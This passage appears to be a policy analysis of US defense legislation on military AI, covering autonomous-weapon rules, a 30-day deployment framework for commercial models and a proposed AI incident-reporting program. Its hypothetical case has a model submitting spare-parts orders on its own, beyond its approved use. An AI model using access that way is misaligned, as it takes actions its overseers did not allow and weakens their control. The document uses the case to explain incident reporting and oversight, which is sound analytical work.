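The bill would put the directive's review process into law, so that a future Secretary could not simply drop it. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to make sure that the systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The office may struggle to do so, as the administration has proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds. The record-keeping rule could also be hard to meet, because a large AI model has no readable chain of logic to store. The Pentagon would have to decide what counts as a record of the model's logic.

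The Senate text is specific about the machine but doesn't settle what a person must do before a strike. The Arms Control Association treats the list of features as an attempt to spell out "appropriate" judgment, while NOTUS found that the bill doesn't detail what that judgment would look like. An officer who approved the whole target list after a glance would bear ultimate responsibility for the strikes without having exercised much judgment.

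The Senate text would prohibit the use of these technologies for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, whereas the FY2025 act had only a statement of policy. Members of both parties, including Beyer, had sought such a ban in 2023. The Senate committee did not include a further ban, proposed by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

The bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. It would also permit a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY2027 NDAA Executive Summary*. The Arms Control Association describes that command as mandatory, but the committee's own wording is more likely to be right. The bill's support for the technology may be why the Republican majority accepted the rules into the base text within days, though they largely follow a bill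 that Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on June 8. Several other Democratic senators had their own proposals, such as Adam Schiff's *S. 4697* (2026) on design and safety requirements for autonomous weapons.

### The Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs bill

Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs, and Republican Tom Barrett of Michigan, introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act on July 17, 2026. Beyer argued that no machine should have the power "to decide to kill a human being on its own."

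The bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*. Because of the "or," oversight alone seems to be enough. A person who watched an autonomous weapon and could stop it might satisfy the bill without approving any particular attack. If the sponsors want a person to approve each lethal decision, they should probably delete the other two options.

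Another, stricter clause would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI for five years after enactment. In the targeting example, the officer would need something like a human analyst's assessment before approving a building as a target. Neither the House nor the Senate bill appears to require this. The check would slow planning, which is partly its purpose. However, an outdated map made by humans would also satisfy the requirement. Missile defense would be exempt, presumably because it leaves people too little time to decide.

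### Binding law or flexible policy

Campaigners for a binding rule think the decision to kill is too serious to leave to a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. A coalition of faith leaders called on Congress in April 2026 to require "meaningful human control" of AI-enabled weapons. Human Rights Watch has argued for years that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants, and that it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for their unlawful killings. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worries that if AI makes killing easier, it will also make wars easier to start.

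On the other side, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy could be outdated within six months and that the United States must be able to respond to what its adversaries field. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight by Congress but expects trouble "loosening the restrictions in a timely fashion" as the technology improves. An NDAA comes only once a year and can stall, as the FY2027 bill has.

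This is a good argument against putting test procedures or model requirements in a statute, but a weaker one against a short rule about who decides, which wouldn't go out of date when a better model came along. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, takes roughly this position. He says the directive was written to adapt to new technology, and he isn't very worried about an update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he also thinks Congress could make a difference with a law that "enshrines the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force.

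The case for legislation also depends on how far one trusts the Pentagon to police itself. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz point out that Trump's memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. Section 1513 fits that approach, since the Pentagon would still write the rules and judge its own compliance. The Senate's bill would at least put some of the requirements into law.

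### What the votes reveal about Smith and Rogers

The House Armed Services Committee adopted the CITI print, including section 1513, by voice vote, according to its *FY27 NDAA Committee Markup Amendment Tracker*, so no member's position was recorded. The tracker lists sponsors and tallies for other amendments but not their subjects, so it doesn't show whether the committee rejected a stricter rule. Jacobs lost six recorded votes at the markup. Roll Call reported that two of them, both 25 to 31, were about transfers of Pentagon money and the use of force in Mexico. Any of the other four could have been about autonomous weapons.

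The House passed a related amendment by voice vote from Vern Buchanan, a Florida Republican. It calls for a report on AI-powered threats to the military, including foreign adversaries' use of AI for targeting, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Floor Amendment Tracker*. The amendment would not limit American weapons, and it isn't clear whether the House voted on any that would. Beyer and his colleagues introduced their bill a month after the June 18 deadline for floor amendments listed in the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026), although the House did take up some late amendments. Their remaining chance this year is the compromise text.

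The record on Smith and Rogers is thin. Rogers let section 1513 into the bill, so he was presumably willing to have the Pentagon rewrite its rules and include targeting software in them. That doesn't show whether he would accept a legal requirement for human approval. He told the House on July 22 that some members disagreed with provisions in the bill, but he did not single out section 1513.

Smith's record on the bill is no more revealing. He voted against it in July, but his party's main objections had nothing to do with section 1513. He supported the FY2026 act, but its waiver reports were such a small part of it that his support isn't good evidence he cared about them. A dated statement from either man on whether a person must approve lethal force would be better evidence than any of these votes, but there is no obvious one in the proceedings on the FY2027 bill.

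## Getting commercial AI models into military use, and keeping them secure

The targeting program in the example above would probably run on an AI model built by a private company. Before an officer can use such a model, the Pentagon has to buy it, check it for security flaws and install it on its own networks. HASC began to legislate on these steps in earnest in 2023, when it mostly asked for plans. The House's FY2027 bill aims more specifically to get new AI systems onto Pentagon platforms within 30 days.

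### First steps in the FY2024 act

The FY2024 act, the first with Gallagher as head of the CITI subcommittee, became law about a year after ChatGPT came out. Section 1544 required the Secretary of Defense to schedule reviews of the department's 2018 AI strategy, issue guidance on adopting AI and using it ethically, and write a plan for using and securing generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code. The Pentagon could decide most of the content of these documents.

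Section 1542 ordered the CDAO to develop a "bug bounty" program that would pay outsiders to find flaws in the general-purpose AI models the Pentagon was building into its work. The Pentagon had already paid hackers to attack its websites in 2016. Programmers can usually correct a faulty line of code, but flaws in AI models are harder to fix because developers can often only make a bad response to a prompt less likely.

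Gallagher also chaired the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and he saw military AI largely as part of that competition. After leaving Congress in 2024, he joined Palantir, which owns Maven, to run its defense business.

### The FY2026 act and the House print

By the time Congress wrote the FY2026 act, the Pentagon was buying the most advanced commercial models. In July 2025 it announced contracts of up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

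Section 1512 of the act requires a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity and governance of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy must address counterfeit parts, unauthorized access, data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to develop physical and digital security requirements for buying AI systems.

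Section 1532 bans the Pentagon from using or buying AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and from High Flyer, the investment fund behind it. The ban also covers other AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Secretary can waive the ban case by case, for research and evaluation or for work such as counterterrorism.

Section 1533 creates the assessment team that the CDAO helps to lead. The team must produce a framework for assessing the models already in use, guidance for evaluating future ones, and a process for reviewing and approving particular uses, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA*. Riskier uses are supposed to get deeper assessments. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards, thinks the section puts oversight on a "durable institutional footing." That may be optimistic, because an assessment protects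 soldiers only if a bad result can keep a model out of use, and the section seems to leave that decision to the Pentagon.

Section 1534 sets up a task force on AI "sandboxes," isolated computing environments for experiments and training. Section 1535 creates a steering committee to shape the Pentagon's strategy for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, and determine what resources it would need.

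Few of these provisions were in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 3838—Streamlining Procurement for Effective Execution and Delivery*, the draft that Bacon and Khanna's subcommittee released in June 2025.

| House subcommittee's print | FY2026 act |
|---|---|
| AI content in annual cybersecurity training (section 1512) | Kept, as section 1515 |
| Faster security authorization for software, with more reporting (section 1501) | Mandatory timelines for officials who authorize cloud-hosted services (section 1521) |
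| A "software bill of materials" for AI, meaning a list of a system's components (section 1531) | Broader security policy and purchasing requirements (sections 1512 and 1513) |
| Up to 12 lines of effort on generative AI (section 1533) | No counterpart among the act's AI sections |
| Pilot programs using commercial AI to maintain ground vehicles (section 1532) | No counterpart among the act's AI sections |
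| No equivalent | Ban on Chinese models, assessment team, sandboxes and steering committee (sections 1532 to 1535) |

The missing items from the print could have moved to another part of the law, which is very long. The four provisions in the last row must have entered the bill some way other than through Bacon and Khanna's print. The negotiators left out a ban on state AI laws that some Republican leaders had wanted to attach.

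### Thirty days from release to deployment

Section 1512 of the House's FY2027 bill would have the CDAO establish an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework." According to the House Armed Services Committee's print, the framework aims to let the department deploy AI systems on its "enterprise AI platforms" within 30 days after they become publicly available. An enterprise platform is centrally managed and serves several parts of the department, so a platform for a single weapon program would not qualify. GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon launched in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, looks like a clear example of an enterprise platform.

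Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 had already set the subcommittee's 30-day target, calling for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. The strategy held that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," according to Semafor's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies*. Alignment here means how reliably an AI system does what people intend. The House would in effect write the Pentagon's target into law and add some security conditions.

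The framework has five elements:

1. **Onboarding.** Standard steps for deploying a vendor's system, including a security review, a technical assessment and integration with other Pentagon systems.
2. **Security testing.** This includes adversarial testing, in which testers attack the system, and an assessment of risks in its supply chain.
3. **Several classification levels.** The CDAO must be able to deploy systems on both classified and unclassified platforms, with suitable security controls and separation of data.
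4. **Streamlined authorization.** Officials can reuse earlier paperwork and rely on security controls that the platform already has, then monitor the system continuously.
5. **A registry.** It tracks each system's version history, performance, security status and compliance.

The bill sets no deadline for creating the framework, and the Pentagon would not break the law if a model took 60 days. To put pressure on the department, the bill would require the CDAO to measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorize, deploy and update AI systems, and to tell Congress in each fiscal year from 2027 to 2030 how close the department is to the target.

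### Reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities

Section 1501 would create a permanent department-wide program for reporting, tracking and fixing problems with AI systems, from development through operation. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, calls the program the first of its kind but says many of its details are vague.

A "covered AI incident" is an event in which an AI system does any of the following:

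- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission "guardrails"
- materially degrades a mission's performance or reliability, in real or realistic conditions
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm

The last item includes near misses, which aviation safety programs collect because they are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

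A "covered AI vulnerability" is an exploitable weakness or systemic issue in an AI system or a related component that could materially affect a mission, compromise the system, create a safety risk, or lead to unauthorized or unintended behavior. This definition is so broad that most large language models arguably have a covered vulnerability when they are delivered, because somebody can usually find a jailbreak that works. The official in charge will need a way to separate these cases from the urgent ones.

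The Secretary would choose that official, who need not be the CDAO. People would have to report incidents and vulnerabilities promptly, and the official would sort them by the level of response they need:

| Level | What the bill requires |
|---|---|
| Local | Nothing further |
| Program | The official coordinates whatever response the Secretary considers appropriate, such as retesting or limits on deployment |
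| Department-wide | The same, plus a written corrective action plan and confirmation that any fixes in it are in place "before continued operational use" |

Only the top level could force the military to stop using a system temporarily, but the bill gives no criteria for choosing a level. Commanders who depended on a system would have a strong reason to argue that its failure was a program-level matter.

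Service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could report problems through a protected process. The Pentagon could not punish someone who reported in good faith, whether through a personnel decision or a contract, "on the basis of that report alone." This should make AI companies more willing to disclose flaws in their own products. The clause might not help an engineer whose private employer fired them for reporting, since it mainly covers retaliation by the Pentagon.

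The Secretary would report to the defense committees every year from 2027 through 2031. The reports would give the number of incidents and vulnerabilities at each level, the main trends and corrective actions, and any recommended changes to policy. They would be unclassified, with an optional classified annex, so outsiders might get some figures on how often military AI fails.

### One model, from release to incident

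Suppose a company releases a new model on March 1. Because the CDAO's staff already know the vendor and the hosting platform has approved security controls, they can reuse much of the earlier paperwork. Testers spend two weeks trying to jailbreak the model and extract data from it. Officials authorize it for unclassified work, the registry records the version, and staff across the department start using it on March 29.

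One approved use of the model is to read maintenance records and draft orders for spare parts, which a supply clerk then checks and sends. In May, a clerk at an air base notices that the model has been sending orders itself. It has access to the ordering system so it can look up part numbers, and nobody has blocked it from submitting forms. The orders were all correct, so no harm has occurred.

This is still a covered incident, because the model operated outside its approved limits. The clerk reports it and is protected from retaliation for doing so. The official obtains the logs, which the program must provide when they are needed for an investigation, and uses the registry to see where else the same version is running. Four other bases have given it the same access.

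The official could reasonably call this a department-wide matter. The Pentagon would then need a written plan, perhaps to remove the model's permission to submit orders and retest it. Somebody would have to confirm the fix before the bases continued using the model. If the official called it a local matter, the bill would require nothing more, and the other four bases might not hear about it.

The company may well have released a newer model by May, and that model would have its own 30-day deadline. The bill does not specify whether a corrective plan for one version applies to the next.

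### Can the Pentagon test a model properly in 30 days?

On paper, the 30-day target doesn't conflict with the testing. The House bill requires the framework to comply with all the testing rules that apply to Pentagon systems. The target isn't binding, so testing can take longer than 30 days.

Whether thirty days is enough probably depends on the use. It seems feasible for a model that drafts emails and summarizes documents on an unclassified network, especially if the company lets the Pentagon test it before the public release. The thirty days start only when the system becomes publicly available, so early access would give the Pentagon extra time. Reusing authorizations also helps, because much of a security review concerns the platform, which stays the same when the model changes.

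But testers can't carry over their old results about the model's own behavior, because a new version can fail in ways that the old one didn't. Some failures also appear only when people use the model for real work, as in the spare parts example, and reused paperwork wouldn't reveal those. Thirty days looks much too short for realistic trials of a strike-planning model with the officers who would use it. Section 1513 of the same bill would require testing such systems in proportion to risk, and it sets no 30-day target.

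The bill's weakness is that the framework would require the CDAO to report how long the process takes but not how many flaws testers found or missed. Congress would get separate figures on incidents, but nobody would have to check whether models that went through quickly caused more of them. Because the CDAO would have to explain every missed target to Congress, it would be tempted to shorten the tests. A simple correction would be to have it also report the share of systems that have a serious incident in their first six months.

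The bill also leaves the model assessments under FY2026 section 1533 off its list of earlier requirements that the framework must fit with. The list names only FY2024 section 1544 and FY2026 sections 1512 and 1513, but it isn't exclusive, so the omission is probably an oversight and not an exemption. Still, the negotiators should add section 1533, because its assessments are the closest thing in current law to a test of whether a model is good enough for a particular job.

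### What the subcommittee wants to know about AI agents

The FY2027 print also contains directive report language on AI agents, which carry out multistep tasks with limited supervision. In one item, the House Armed Services Committee asks the Secretary for a report by March 1, 2027, on Project Thunderforge, a Defense Innovation Unit effort to use agents in military planning. The committee wants to know how the project has affected the speed and quality of planning, whether it can find strategies that planners would miss, and how the Pentagon will move it beyond the prototype stage.

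Another item calls for a briefing from the CDAO by March 31, 2027, on the department's wider strategy for AI agents. The briefing must identify at least five efforts that already use agents to support military operations, compare the security and cost of different cloud arrangements, and describe any barriers to rapid deployment. A third item calls for a report by the same date on AI that can run without a network connection, with at least three commercial products suitable for trials identified in the report.

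Nearly all of these questions come from people who want the technology to spread. None is directly about how often agents make mistakes or exceed their instructions, though the incident program would eventually collect some of that information.

The print is the best available evidence of what Bacon and Khanna want from military AI. Bacon is a retired Air Force general, and Khanna represents part of Silicon Valley. Under their leadership the subcommittee has favored quick adoption of commercial products, with security checks and reports to Congress but few outright limits on use. It is hard to tell from this where the two men differ, because a print is a joint product that staff largely draft, and both leaders had reasons to keep it uncontroversial.

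### The committee's leaders and the Anthropic dispute

In early 2026 the Pentagon asked its AI suppliers to permit use of their models for "all lawful purposes." Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth moved to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label normally applied to companies with links to foreign adversaries. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2 to 1 in September, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A California court, however, had found a parallel designation unconstitutional.

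HASC's leaders largely stayed out of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The day before Trump's order, a committee staffer said HASC was tracking the dispute but had not weighed in, according to Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026). Hegseth then formally notified several committees, including Armed Services, of the designation, writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available," Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* reported. Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican who leads another HASC subcommittee, gave a statement for NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry* about keeping ahead of adversaries in AI, but did not address the designation.

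The FY2027 print does not address the dispute either. It does not limit when the Pentagon may designate an American company a supply-chain risk, or settle whether a supplier may attach conditions to its model. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April 2026 that Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or their reliability. The assessment team and the ban on Chinese models are exceptions, but Congress had not legislated on the question at the center of the dispute. The framework could reinforce the designation, because a new Anthropic model would presumably fail the framework's supply-chain check even if it passed the other tests.

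Rogers and Smith agree on buying technology faster, which was the purpose of their SPEED Act. They differ more on how closely Congress should watch how the Pentagon uses what it buys. In March 2026, after reports that the military had used Anthropic's software to plan strikes on Iran, NOTUS interviewed both men for *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. Rogers acknowledged that Congress didn't have enough detail to know whether a person always approved a strike. "My plate is full already," he said. "I'm not looking for detail like that."

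Rogers's answer was strange for a question that the Pentagon itself treats as fundamental, though a chair has a lot to oversee during a war, and he later let the incident program and its annual reports into his bill. Wittman told NOTUS that there was "never a situation" without a human in the loop, but Rogers didn't think Congress was in a position to know that.

Smith said Congress needed "a lot more information" about AI on the battlefield and promised to push for classified briefings with senior officials. He did not call for limits on its use. He becomes chair in January and will then be able to schedule hearings on the subject.
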